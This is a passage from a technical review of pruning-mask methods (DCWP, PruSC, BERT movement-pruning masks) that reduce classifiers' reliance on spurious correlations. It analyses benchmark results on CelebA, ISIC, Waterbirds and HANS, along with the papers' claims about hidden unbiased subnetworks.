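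Low precision matters because extra weight cannot make up for it. If the mined set has precision *P*, a share *r* of the remaining examples is bias-conflicting, and the mined set's mean loss counts λ times as much as the other mean, then bias-conflicting examples receive a share

$$\frac{\lambda P + r}{\lambda + 1}$$

of the total weight. As λ grows, this share approaches *P*. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it can therefore reach about 86% with the usual mining but only about 20% with early stopping, while a balanced set of ten classes and ten corruptions would need 90%. Low recall is less harmful, provided that the examples found resemble those missed.

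The usual mining was also poor on Biased FFHQ. Its precision and recall imply a mined set of about 98 images, of which 30 were bias-conflicting, so it missed 66 of the 96 bias-conflicting images. Balancing the two classes and two genders would require putting half the weight on bias-conflicting images, but this mined set allows at most 31%. That may be one reason DCWP gained only eight points there.

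Mining mistakes works only if the training set contains bias-conflicting examples and the biased network gets them wrong. If the spurious feature predicts the training labels perfectly, as in *Agree to Disagree*, there are no such examples. A network trained for a long time may also make too few mistakes. When Le and colleagues applied DCWP to a network with about 99% training accuracy, they had to collect mistakes from earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Their version scored 73.2% on the worst group in CelebA, below the 79.3% that Park and colleagues report, and it did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. These results may understate DCWP's performance, because mining mistakes from early checkpoints resembles the weaker of the two mining methods in the table. But Le and colleagues suspect that the method has a more basic flaw, because even an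 early network may make too few informative mistakes to reveal a spurious attribute that is easy to learn and strongly tied to a class.

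## PruSC: a search guided by clusters of similar images

Le and colleagues' method, Pruning Spurious Correlations (PruSC), looks for the spurious attribute in a network's internal representations rather than in its mistakes. It assumes that a network relying on a spurious attribute will form similar representations of images that share it. PruSC clusters the training images by the similarity of these representations, then trains a mask that breaks up the clusters. It needs class labels but no group labels, even for choosing settings on validation data. A network that makes no mistakes on its training set still has representations to cluster, so PruSC can start from a fully trained network without earlier checkpoints.

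### What the clusters follow

To check the assumption, Le and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and recorded the output of its last hidden layer for the training images. They grouped these outputs with k-means, which divides points into *k* clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own. Purity is the share of images that match the most common label in their cluster. The last two rows of the table show the purity that clusters would have if they followed only one of the two labels, calculated from the group sizes in the training set.

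| Clusters | Purity by class (%) | Purity by gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55 | 96.48 |
| 8 | 97.01 | 97.32 |
| 16 | 97.00 | 97.80 |
| Split exactly by class | 100 | 96.43 |
| Split exactly by gender | 96.43 | 100 |

The clusters are slightly purer by gender than by class, which Le and colleagues take as support for their assumption. But the two labels almost coincide in their training set, so purity can hardly show which one the clusters follow. Clusters based only on hair colour would still be 96.4% pure by gender.

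The labels coincide because this training set differs from the usual one. Its 74,560 images comprise 53,483 men without blond hair, 18,417 blond women, 1,558 women without blond hair and 1,102 blond men. Three of these groups are about a fifth smaller than in the standard training set, but the group of women without blond hair is 98% smaller. As a result, 92% of the women are blond, compared with 24% in the standard set, and hair colour is tied to gender much more closely than in other CelebA experiments. These counts do not match the proportions in the paper's description of the dataset.

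Two-dimensional plots of the representations are better evidence for the assumption. Among people without blond hair, young people and people with beards fall into separate regions, although the network never saw labels for age or beards. Le and colleagues left out images with more than one of the plotted attributes, which probably makes the regions look more distinct than they are. They also trained this network less thoroughly than the one in the main comparison, to a training accuracy of 95% instead of about 99%.

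### From clusters to a mask

PruSC first uses the clusters to build a class-balanced search set, typically with about 10% of the training images. A cluster counts as dominated by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class, and as neutral otherwise. For each class, PruSC takes all of the class's images in clusters dominated by another class. It then draws equally from the class's images in the clusters it dominates and in neutral clusters until it has enough.

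Suppose the search set must contain 3,700 blond people, and 500 blond people sit in clusters dominated by other hair colours. If four clusters are neutral or dominated by blond hair, each contributes (3,700 − 500)/4 = 800 images. The 500 misplaced people make up 2.6% of blond people in the training set but 13.5% of those in the search set. Many would be blond men, because a network that relies on gender tends to place them near other men. PruSC can therefore give bias-conflicting images extra weight without identifying them, much as DCWP does by collecting mistakes.

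The next step freezes the network's weights and trains a mask with the Gumbel method of Csordás and colleagues. The objective is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\sum_i l_i + \beta L_{\text{con}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, the second term is the sparsity penalty, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. The last term is a contrastive loss like DCWP's, but it chooses the images to compare by cluster. For a given image, the positives, which the loss pulls closer, are images of the same class from other clusters. The negatives, which it pushes away, are images from the same cluster, whatever their class. Since the clusters are nearly pure by class, most of the negatives belong to the same class as the image itself. The loss therefore mostly separates images that the classifier should label alike, and the cross-entropy has to keep the classes apart.

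This odd choice of negatives improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The full method reached 89.7%, compared with 73.1% when Le and colleagues used only negatives of a different class. They explain that a pure cluster contains few such images. When they ignored the clusters and chose positives and negatives by class alone, accuracy was 61.5%. That version also pulls together images within a cluster, which probably share the spurious attribute.

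After the search, PruSC fine-tunes the surviving weights on the search set for two to five epochs, using only cross-entropy.

### Results on faces, skin images and birds

The second benchmark in the study uses images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and the task is to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Of the 17,881 benign images that Le and colleagues retrieved, 8,349 show a coloured patch attached to the patient's skin, while none of the 2,513 malignant images do. A network can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. To test for this, the researchers digitally added patches to malignant images, outside the lesion. The training set contains no malignant images with patches.

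The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. Last-layer retraining freezes the encoder. The table shows its results with a group-balanced set and with PruSC's search set, which is balanced only by class.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 49.7 | 34.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced groups | Yes | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.7 | 59.0 |
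| Last-layer retraining, PruSC's search set | No | 67.7 | 48.8 |
| DCWP | No | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| PruSC | No | 89.7 | 75.1 |

On CelebA, PruSC slightly outperforms both methods that use group labels. The unusual training set makes it risky to compare these scores with those from other papers.

On ISIC, Group DRO and last-layer retraining with balanced groups used artificially patched malignant images in training, since neither could run with a group missing. PruSC used none and still more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training. This was possible because some benign images have patches and others don't. If the two kinds fall into different clusters, the contrastive loss pulls them together and makes the patch less prominent in the representation, which should also help with patched malignant images. DCWP had no patched malignant images to mine, which may help explain its smaller gain.

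An experiment with a different method supports this explanation. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) re-expressed a network's features as a larger set of more specific ones and switched off the 1% most correlated with the patches. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 33.5% to 74.9%. Accuracy still reached 74.3% when they used only labelled benign images, so the variation within one class was enough to find the features that represent patches.

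The results of Ahsan and colleagues also suggest that the small lead of last-layer retraining over PruSC on ISIC may depend on the size of the retraining set. Le and colleagues retrained the last layer on 60 images per group. In the experiments by Ahsan and colleagues, last-layer retraining reached only 30.3% with 50 images per group, and 73.0% with 200.

PruSC gained less on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.5%, while DCWP lowered accuracy to 66.4%. In a 2024 version of the paper, ordinary training reached only 63.3% on this dataset and PruSC reached 79.8%, compared with 85.6% for last-layer retraining with group labels and 87.0% for Group DRO.

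Le and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker result. Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, which favors methods that train or tune on it. PruSC also searches on only about 480 images, sampled without regard to species, so the mask may remove weights needed for species that the sample hardly covers.

### Six attributes in CelebA

Since PruSC never uses the identity of the spurious attribute, it might reduce reliance on several attributes at once. Le and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair. They divided the test images into four groups by hair colour and gender, then repeated the division with each of five other attributes in place of gender. Group DRO used labels for gender only. The table gives the worst-group accuracy in per cent for each division.

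| Attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO | PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| No beard | 37.5 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| Heavy makeup | 79.6 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Lipstick | 79.4 | 89.6 | 88.7 |
| Young | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Pale skin | 83.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |

PruSC improves on ordinary training for five of the six attributes, but the attributes overlap too much to count as six separate tests. Beards, makeup and lipstick all correlate with gender. Group DRO raised the score for beards by 48 points by correcting for gender alone. The results for beards are also based on few images, since the test set has only 64 blond people with beards. Group DRO classified 55 of them correctly, and PruSC classified 59.

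Age is the exception. PruSC lowered the accuracy on older people without blond hair from 90.9% to 81.4%, and Group DRO lowered it to 84.5%. Grey hair may be part of the reason, because a network that predicts "blond" more readily could easily misclassify it as blond.

### The mask before and after fine-tuning

Le and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only invariant features. Their ablation tests this directly, because it includes the pruned network before any change to its weights. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CelebA. The first row is the original network from the six-attribute test, and every fine-tuning run uses PruSC's search set.

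| Mask | Fine-tuning | Contrastive loss | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Unbiased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 50.2 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| Yes | None | For the mask | 43.7 | 89.6 | 74.4 |
| Yes | All surviving weights | For the mask | 89.6 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Yes | All surviving weights | None | 41.8 | 91.5 | 73.9 |
| Yes | All surviving weights | For both steps | 67.7 | 83.7 | 80.4 |
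| None | All weights | None | 78.9 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| None | All weights | For fine-tuning | 67.4 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| None | Last layer only | None | 79.5 | 83.8 | 85.5 |

The mask alone makes the network worse on the groups where gender is a misleading cue. Average accuracy hardly changes, but worst-group accuracy falls by 6.5 points and unbiased accuracy by 7.2. The subnetwork with its original weights therefore seems to depend more on gender than the full network does. It does not meet even the weaker standard of the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, which only requires a subnetwork to do better than the full network.

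The 89.6% was measured after fine-tuning, so it is not evidence of what the original network contained. The failed search doesn't rule out a subnetwork free of spurious features in the original network, since another search might have found one.

Most of PruSC's gain is available without a mask. Fine-tuning the full network on the search set raises worst-group accuracy by 28.7 points, compared with 39.4 for PruSC, and retraining only the last layer does about as well as fine-tuning. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar also found, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, that last-layer retraining can work well without group labels, and that balancing the classes alone sometimes provides a large part of the gain. PruSC's search set raises the share of blond people from 26% to 50%, so class balance could explain much of the improvement here. *On the Unreasonable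 Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* describes gains even when the retraining data are an imbalanced part of the training set.

After fine-tuning on the same images, the pruned network still scores 10.7 points higher than the full one. The choice of weights also matters, because a mask trained without the contrastive loss reaches only 41.8% after fine-tuning. Simply having fewer weights does not help on CelebA, although Le and colleagues motivate pruning partly by capacity. In their toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, a network trained with half its weights randomly masked did depend less on the spurious feature.

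One possible explanation for the jump from 43.7% to 89.6% is that the mask improves the representation, but the final layer no longer fits it. The contrastive loss can considerably rearrange the encoder's output, while the final layer's weights still suit the old arrangement. The stored values in the batch normalisation layers may also be out of date, as they were in BISE. Fine-tuning would then mainly repair these mismatches. It is brief, since five epochs on a tenth of the data amount to 1% of the original network's 50 epochs of training.

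The other explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features, and the mask makes the right changes easier. Retraining only the final layer of the pruned network would help decide between the two, because the encoder would keep its original weights, but none of the ablation runs does this. A high score in such a run would support the claim that the original encoder contains a part whose output is a good basis for a new final layer, which is narrower than the published claim.

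In plots of the finished network, images of people with different attributes mix within the class without blond hair, whereas after DCWP they remain grouped by gender. The plots do not settle the question, because they show the network after fine-tuning and because a two-dimensional plot can omit information that a classifier could still extract. In BISE's digit network, a mask that greatly improved accuracy left most of the colour information in place.

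A later paper, *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), introduces a more direct measure, a score for how much each neuron depends on spurious features. On ISIC, PruSC lowered the average score in a ResNet-18 from 0.40 to 0.18 and raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73%. The paper also found that removing the part of the network that encodes patches removes some information about malignancy. If the same weights carry both kinds of information, a mask over frozen weights cannot separate them completely.

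The size of the mask's contribution is uncertain because the ablation covers only one dataset and one kind of network. Retraining the last layer on PruSC's search set gave 79.5% with the ResNet-18 but 67.7% with the ResNet-50 in the main comparison, and that 11.8-point difference is larger than the mask's 10.7 points. The ablation also lacks a run that fine-tunes on a random class-balanced subset, which would separate the effect of choosing images by cluster from the effect of balancing classes.

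### When clusters are good stand-ins for groups

PruSC needs the spurious attribute to vary between clusters that contain the same class. With two clusters, the split might simply follow the classes, and an image would have almost no partners of its own class in the other cluster. With very many clusters, several could share both the class and the spurious attribute, and pulling their images together would not reduce the network's reliance on the attribute. The purity figures change little between 4 and 16 clusters, but they hardly distinguish class from gender, so they are a poor guide to the best number of clusters.

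If the clusters follow a feature that the task needs, the contrastive loss can do harm. For example, if clusters of landbirds corresponded to species, the loss would push apart birds of the same species and weaken the features that identify them. If the clusters follow something unrelated to both the task and the spurious attribute, positives and negatives would share the spurious attribute about equally often, and the loss would not train the mask to remove that attribute.

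Le and colleagues tested two other ways of forming the groups on CelebA, keeping PruSC's other settings the same. One used true gender labels and balanced all four groups in the search set. The other divided the images by whether an early version of the network had misclassified them, as in the weaker form of mistake mining. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each group, with DCWP for comparison.

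| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.5 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 50.2 |
| DCWP | 75.9 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 81.8 |
| PruSC with early mistakes | 68.7 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 64.9 |
| PruSC with gender labels | 84.8 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 87.7 |
| PruSC with clusters | 90.5 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 91.2 |

When PruSC divides images by early mistakes instead of by cluster, worst-group accuracy drops from 89.6% to 64.9%, and accuracy on dark-haired women is lower than under ordinary training. Le and colleagues explain that dividing images into mistakes and successes does not separate the values of the spurious attribute well, so the contrastive loss pushes apart the wrong images.

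More surprisingly, clusters beat the true gender labels by almost five points. Le and colleagues suggest that clusters suit the contrastive loss better because both depend on distances between representations. Clusters can also reflect several attributes, while gender labels reflect only one. However, the settings had been chosen for clusters, and tuning them for gender labels might have narrowed the gap.

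The table also shows that treating the groups more equally lowers performance on two of them. PruSC gains 41 points on blond men and 12 on dark-haired women, but loses 9 on blond women and 8 on dark-haired men. PruSC now does worst on blond women, one of the two groups the original network handled best.

Clustering may work less well when minority groups are smaller or the spurious attribute is more complicated. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They used the clusters as group labels for several correction methods and found that Spectral Relevance Analysis struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. PruSC clusters representations instead of maps, so the result doesn't apply to it directly,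 but PruSC also depends on clusters that reflect the spurious attribute.

On CelebA, PruSC worked best when it removed about 40% to 50% of the weights, and both average and worst-group accuracy fell once it removed more than 70%. Below 70%, average accuracy stayed nearly constant while worst-group accuracy varied much more, so someone without group labels could use average accuracy to avoid pruning too much, but not to find the best pruning level. Delzer and Bender found that even with group labels, choosing settings becomes unreliable when the validation set contains few minority examples.

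## Two mask searches in BERT text classifiers

BISE's result on CivilComments suggests that mask searches can work on text as well as images. Two studies from 2022 had already searched BERT classifiers for subnetworks that rely less on shortcuts in wording. Each trained a simple second model and used its confidence in the correct answer to estimate how easily a shortcut could solve each training example. Neither study used hand-annotated group labels.

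### Word overlap and negation

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, contains 392,702 pairs. If the hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words, the answer is often entailment, and if it contains a negation word such as "not", the answer is often contradiction. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears.

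The HANS test set shows whether a classifier relies on word overlap. Every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For instance, "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor". A classifier that equates overlap with entailment scores 50%.

PAWS applies the same idea to Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. PAWS includes pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and the same question with the cities swapped. A third task, FEVER, is to judge whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often reveals the answer, and the FEVER-Symmetric test set removes such clues.

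### Movement pruning with frozen weights

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) started from BERT-base models already trained in the ordinary way on one of these tasks. (Papers on BERT call this step fine-tuning, but it is separate from any later training of the surviving weights.) Meissner and colleagues froze the weights and searched for a mask with movement pruning, a method that Sanh, Wolf and Rush introduced in 2020.

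Movement pruning gives each weight $w_i$ a score $s_i$ and removes the weight if its score is below a threshold. If $b_i$ is the resulting mask entry and η the learning rate, the straight-through estimator updates the score by

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \eta\, w_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial (w_i b_i)}.$$

A weight's score rises when increasing the weight's magnitude would lower the loss. In the original method, the weights train at the same time, so a weight's score rises as it moves away from zero, which is why the method is called movement pruning. With frozen weights, the procedure becomes a mask search much like the earlier ones, with a sparsity penalty but no random sampling.

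Meissner and colleagues combined this search with a loss that gives less weight to examples a weak model already solves. In its usual form, the loss for one example is

$$\ell = -(1-\beta)\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the pruned network gives to the correct class and β is the probability that the weak model gives to it. An example with β = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its ordinary influence, and one with β = 0.2 keeps four-fifths. DCWP divides examples into mistakes and successes, whereas this loss also uses how confident the weak model was.

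The weak model was either a full-sized BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples, about 0.5% of the training set, or the two-layer BERT-Tiny trained on all the data. Both rest on the assumption that a model with so little data or capacity will learn mainly shortcuts, so nobody has to specify the shortcut. But the loss also reduces the weight of examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, and it cannot correct for a shortcut that the weak model fails to learn.

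### Gains on HANS and a possible shift in the answers

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds. "Retraining" means training all of BERT's weights with the debiasing loss. The last column covers entailment pairs from the MNLI validation set whose hypothesis contains a negation word, so the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Method | Weak model | MNLI | HANS | Negation |
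|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 84.38 | 61.97 | 78.47 |
| Mask, ordinary loss | None | 83.15 | 64.16 | 77.87 |
| Retraining | 2,000 examples | 81.02 | 67.06 | 74.82 |
| Retraining | BERT-Tiny | 83.03 | 67.75 | 72.36 |
| Mask | 2,000 examples | 81.85 | 68.69 | 75.58 |
| Mask | BERT-Tiny | 82.24 | 67.86 | 73.95 |
| Mask | Hypothesis only | 82.87 | 64.26 | 79.03 |

The best mask raises HANS accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 2.2 for a mask trained with an ordinary loss. It lowers MNLI accuracy by 2.5 points. About half of that drop also occurs with the ordinary loss, so that half seems to come from pruning itself.

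The best mask beats the best retraining by 0.9 points on HANS, which is too little to establish an advantage. The paper gives no standard deviations, and HANS scores are unusually unstable. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) notes that BERT models trained with different seeds perform similarly on ordinary test data but generalise very differently. Still, a mask over frozen weights does about as well as training every weight.

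HANS accuracy remains poor in absolute terms. A classifier that gets every entailment pair right and scores 61.97% overall is right on 24% of the other pairs, and one that scores 68.69% is right on 37%.

The gains may come merely from masks that make BERT less likely to answer "entailment". Such a mask would raise the HANS score, because the original network's errors come mostly from answering "entailment" too often. It would also lower accuracy on the pairs in the negation column, which are all entailments. Both weak-model masks do lower accuracy there, by 2.9 and 4.5 points.

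The results on paraphrases fit the same explanation. With BERT-Tiny as the weak model, the mask raised accuracy on PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases from 23.37% to 28.56%, but overall PAWS accuracy hardly changed, from 44.28% to 44.34%. The mask must therefore have lowered accuracy on real paraphrases. The paper does not include the simple control of subtracting a constant from the unpruned network's score for "entailment" or "paraphrase", so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better handling of word order.

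To target negation, Meissner and colleagues used a model that reads only the hypothesis, along with a related debiasing loss. Such a model cannot compare the two sentences, so it must rely on clues in the hypothesis. The resulting mask improved the negation score by 0.6 points over ordinary training and left HANS accuracy close to that of the mask trained with the ordinary loss. They present this as evidence that different masks can remove different shortcuts, though the effect is small. The method also requires someone to suspect beforehand that the hypothesis contains a shortcut.

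On FEVER-Symmetric, the better mask raised accuracy from 64.08% to 64.85%, and the other mask did worse than the original network. The better retrained network reached 65.79%. FEVER-Symmetric has only about 700 test examples, so a gain of 0.8 points means five or six more correct predictions.

### Storing and switching masks

A mask has the practical advantage of leaving the original network intact. BERT-base has about 84 million weights in its Transformer layers, so a mask with one bit per weight takes about 10 megabytes, compared with about 440 megabytes for a copy of the whole model at standard precision. A user could store several masks with one network and apply the one that suits the input, or turn the mask off to recover the original accuracy on ordinary text. To choose well, the user still needs some idea of which shortcut is likely to cause errors.

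Meissner and colleagues needed 12 epochs to train the mask, while ordinary training of BERT on MNLI typically takes about three. Because the mask is unstructured, it does not by itself make the network faster.

One of the masks removed more weights from the early layers than from the late ones, and more from the attention modules, which combine information from different words, than from the feedforward modules. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention may be important for encoding the shortcuts. They also suggest that the search may have pruned the early layers more for another reason, which is that the last layers are highly specific to the task and pruning elsewhere reduces accuracy less. Comparing the mask with one trained on the ordinary loss would help separate these explanations, but they analyzed only a debiasing mask.

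Experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues give reason for caution about locating a shortcut this way. The researchers trained masks over BERT's attention heads and found nine heads that appeared in every subnetwork, including those that failed on HANS. Four of the nine mostly linked words that occur in both sentences, so they seemed to detect overlap. But removing just one head in the fourth layer from the full network reduced accuracy on HANS pairs with swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing it together with two other early heads reduced that accuracy to 3.6%, although MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. BERT evidently needs the overlap information to detect when overlap is misleading. A mask over single weights might remove part of a head's function and keep the rest, but heavy pruning in early attention layers does not show that the removed weights served only a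 shortcut.

### Three orders of pruning and training

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, studied the same three tasks over a wide range of sparsity levels. They compared three procedures:

1. Train BERT on the task, freeze it, and learn a mask over the trained weights.
2. Learn a mask in the same way, return the surviving weights to their values from pretraining, and train the subnetwork on the task.
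3. Learn a mask over pretrained BERT and never train its weights on the task.

Only the first procedure leaves the trained classifier's weights unchanged. Its search updates the mask much as frozen movement pruning does, but fixes the sparsity in advance. The search starts by removing the smallest weights in each matrix, then adjusts which weights to keep.

Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier with hand-made features to estimate how easily a shortcut solves an example. For MNLI and QQP, the features measure word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Unlike the weak models of Meissner and colleagues, this method requires someone to name the shortcut, but a computer can calculate the features from the text. Ravuru and Srivastava have since automated the naming by having a language model write candidate shortcuts as short pieces of code.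 They used the results as group labels for retraining the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, which improved HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points without any mask.

Liu and colleagues mostly used a loss called product of experts. It combines the class probabilities of the main network, $p_m$, with those of the linear classifier, $p_b$:

$$L_{\text{PoE}} = -\log\frac{p_m(y)\,p_b(y)}{\sum_k p_m(k)\,p_b(k)}.$$

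Suppose the main network gives each of the three classes the same probability. If the linear classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, so the main network could reduce it only slightly by learning the same clue. If the linear classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At test time, the main network makes predictions without the linear classifier.

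With this loss and only the biased training data, the search found masks for an ordinarily trained BERT-base that improved accuracy on the harder test sets at sparsities from 20% to 70%. The masked networks kept more than 95% of the full network's performance on ordinary test data. A mask trained with the ordinary loss brought only small improvements, on HANS and PAWS.

Liu and colleagues give exact scores for two other models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base (a BERT variant pretrained differently). The masks in the table remove half the weights, and all values are accuracy in per cent.

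| Method | RoBERTa-base, MNLI | RoBERTa-base, HANS | BERT-large, MNLI | BERT-large, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.14 | 68.33 | 86.84 | 69.44 |
| Product of experts, all weights | 86.56 | 76.15 | 86.25 | 76.27 |
| Product of experts, mask only | 85.40 | 75.17 | 85.47 | 75.40 |

In both models, the mask raises the HANS score by six to seven points, within a point of the gain from training all the weights with the same loss. It lowers the MNLI score by about one point more than that training does. The mask again roughly matches retraining, and it also makes the network sparser.

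The result depends on moderate sparsity. At 70% sparsity, BERT-large's HANS accuracy fell to 60.2%, below the original network, and the search failed for some seeds. Increasing the sparsity gradually from 50% to 70% during the search raised accuracy to 70.2%. With sparsity fixed at 90%, BERT-base scored about 53% on HANS, close to the score for always answering "entailment".

PAWS scores are unreliable at these extremes. In the Quora version, 72% of the test pairs are not paraphrases, so a network so degraded that it guesses at random can beat one that relies on word overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore discount improvements on PAWS that come with a sharp drop in performance on ordinary data.

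The search also indirectly used the harder test sets. Performance on ordinary validation data peaked early, when the masks still did badly on the harder sets. Liu and colleagues therefore considered only masks from the last 30% of training and chose among them by ordinary validation accuracy. Someone who hadn't seen the harder examples would have had no obvious reason to skip the early masks.

The second procedure tests whether the arrangement of the surviving weights is enough to prevent reliance on shortcuts. Subnetworks trained from their pretrained values with the ordinary loss did better on the harder test sets than the full BERT trained the same way. But most did clearly better still when this training, too, used the product-of-experts loss, so the arrangement gave only partial protection.

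In the third procedure, masks over pretrained BERT were surprisingly competitive, up to 50% sparsity, with a full BERT trained on the task using the same loss. A mask with tens of millions of entries can thus learn a task that the weights were never trained for. A successful mask is therefore weaker evidence of what the trained classifier had already learned. The masks that Liu and colleagues started from BERT at different stages of task training also weaken this inference.

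### An upper bound with HANS in the search set

Liu and colleagues then asked how good a subnetwork could be if the search set included examples on which the shortcut fails. They added the 30,000 HANS training pairs to MNLI's training set, about 7% of the combined data, and used this data to train masks on a full BERT that had been through ordinary training. This resembles the 2021 oracle search for digits, except that most of the search set is still biased.

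At sparsities from 20% to 70%, masks over the trained BERT reached nearly 100% accuracy on HANS, and their MNLI accuracy stayed close to the full network's. Masks over pretrained BERT also did very well on HANS but worse on MNLI. When the researchers returned the surviving weights to their pretrained values and trained them with the ordinary loss, the subnetwork reached nearly 90% on HANS at 50% sparsity. In DCWP's digit experiment, by contrast, a corrected mask helped little once the weights were trained with the ordinary loss.

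Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT contains sparse subnetworks that are almost free of MNLI's bias. However, the HANS training and test pairs come from the same thirty sentence templates, so a mask could learn the templates without learning to handle word order in general. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced HANS, describes this problem for networks trained in full. Most of those networks did very well on HANS after training on similar examples, though they may have memorised the templates. The benefit extended to a different test set, but it was much larger for short sentences than for long ones. A fairer upper bound would leave some templates out of the search set and test the mask on those.

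On the other two tasks, adding examples from PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric to the search set considerably narrowed the accuracy gap between the ordinary and harder test sets but did not bring accuracy near 100%. The researchers suspect that the 708 extra examples for FEVER-Symmetric, which they copied ten times, were too few.

### Larger language models

Published searches for masks that remove dataset shortcuts from text models appear to cover only classifiers no larger than BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained masks on generative models with billions of weights and tried to remove shortcuts from such models, but apparently did not use learned masks to do so.

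Learned masks have also been used in language models for other purposes. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns masks over trained language models to improve their performance on a task. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) freezes a language model and trains gates on selected neurons to suppress hallucinations, with a penalty that keeps the gated model's predictions close to the original's on other prompts. Training the gates on examples where a shortcut misleads the model, instead of on hallucinations, would be similar to the searches in BERT.

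In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) searched over masks for attention heads in six models, the largest being Llama-2-7B, to reduce gender bias. They measured bias by how much the toxicity of the generated text varied between prompts about different gender groups. Scoring one mask on Llama-2-7B took about 13 minutes, so they trained small networks to predict the scores, which let them try nearly 3,000 masks per second. Bias fell by up to 40%. However, this measure does not show whether a model uses a misleading clue to answer a question.

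Methods aimed more directly at shortcuts select or edit weights without training a mask. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, score neurons by their influence on the model's most confident answer. They then try removing the top-scoring neurons in each layer and keep the choice that works best on about ten examples. Removing these neurons raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 44.9% to 49.7%. MMLU does not isolate questions where a known shortcut leads to the wrong answer, so the gain is weak evidence that the removed neurons implemented a shortcut. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, edit weights to make models less sensitive to irrelevant details in reasoning problems.

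A study of sycophancy illustrates the checks a mask search in a larger model would need. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) looked for weights that make a model give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, as movement pruning does, and set 1,000 to zero in each of two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Both models then gave in to users less often, even on new questions and with new phrasings, and kept nearly all their performance on general benchmarks.

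The models had also become less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources when their first answer was wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights matched the original selection, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection on fresh samples. As with BERT's overlap heads, some of the weights behind the unwanted behaviour also contributed to useful behaviour, and the general benchmarks did not detect the damage.

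## Whether the subnetwork was already in the trained model

Nearly every group that has searched for a debiasing mask concludes that the biased network already contained a better subnetwork. The groups mean different things by this, depending on what they do with the surviving weights once the mask is fixed:

- The subnetwork works as is. Its weights keep the values they had in the trained network, and it relies less on the spurious attribute than the full network does.
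- The subnetwork retrains well. Its weights return to their values before training, and training starts again from there.
- The subnetwork fine-tunes well. Its trained weights are a good starting point for further training.

| Search | Surviving weights after the search | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 oracle search | Unchanged | Works as is |
| MRM | Reset, then retrained | Retrains well |
| FFW | Unchanged | Works as is |
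| BISE | Unchanged, with optional fine-tuning | Works as is; fine-tunes well |
| DCWP | Fine-tuned | Fine-tunes well |
| PruSC | Fine-tuned | Fine-tunes well |
| Meissner and colleagues, masks over trained BERT | Unchanged | Works as is |
| Liu and colleagues, masks over trained BERT | Unchanged | Works as is |
| Liu and colleagues, masks followed by a reset | Reset to pretrained values, then retrained | Retrains well |

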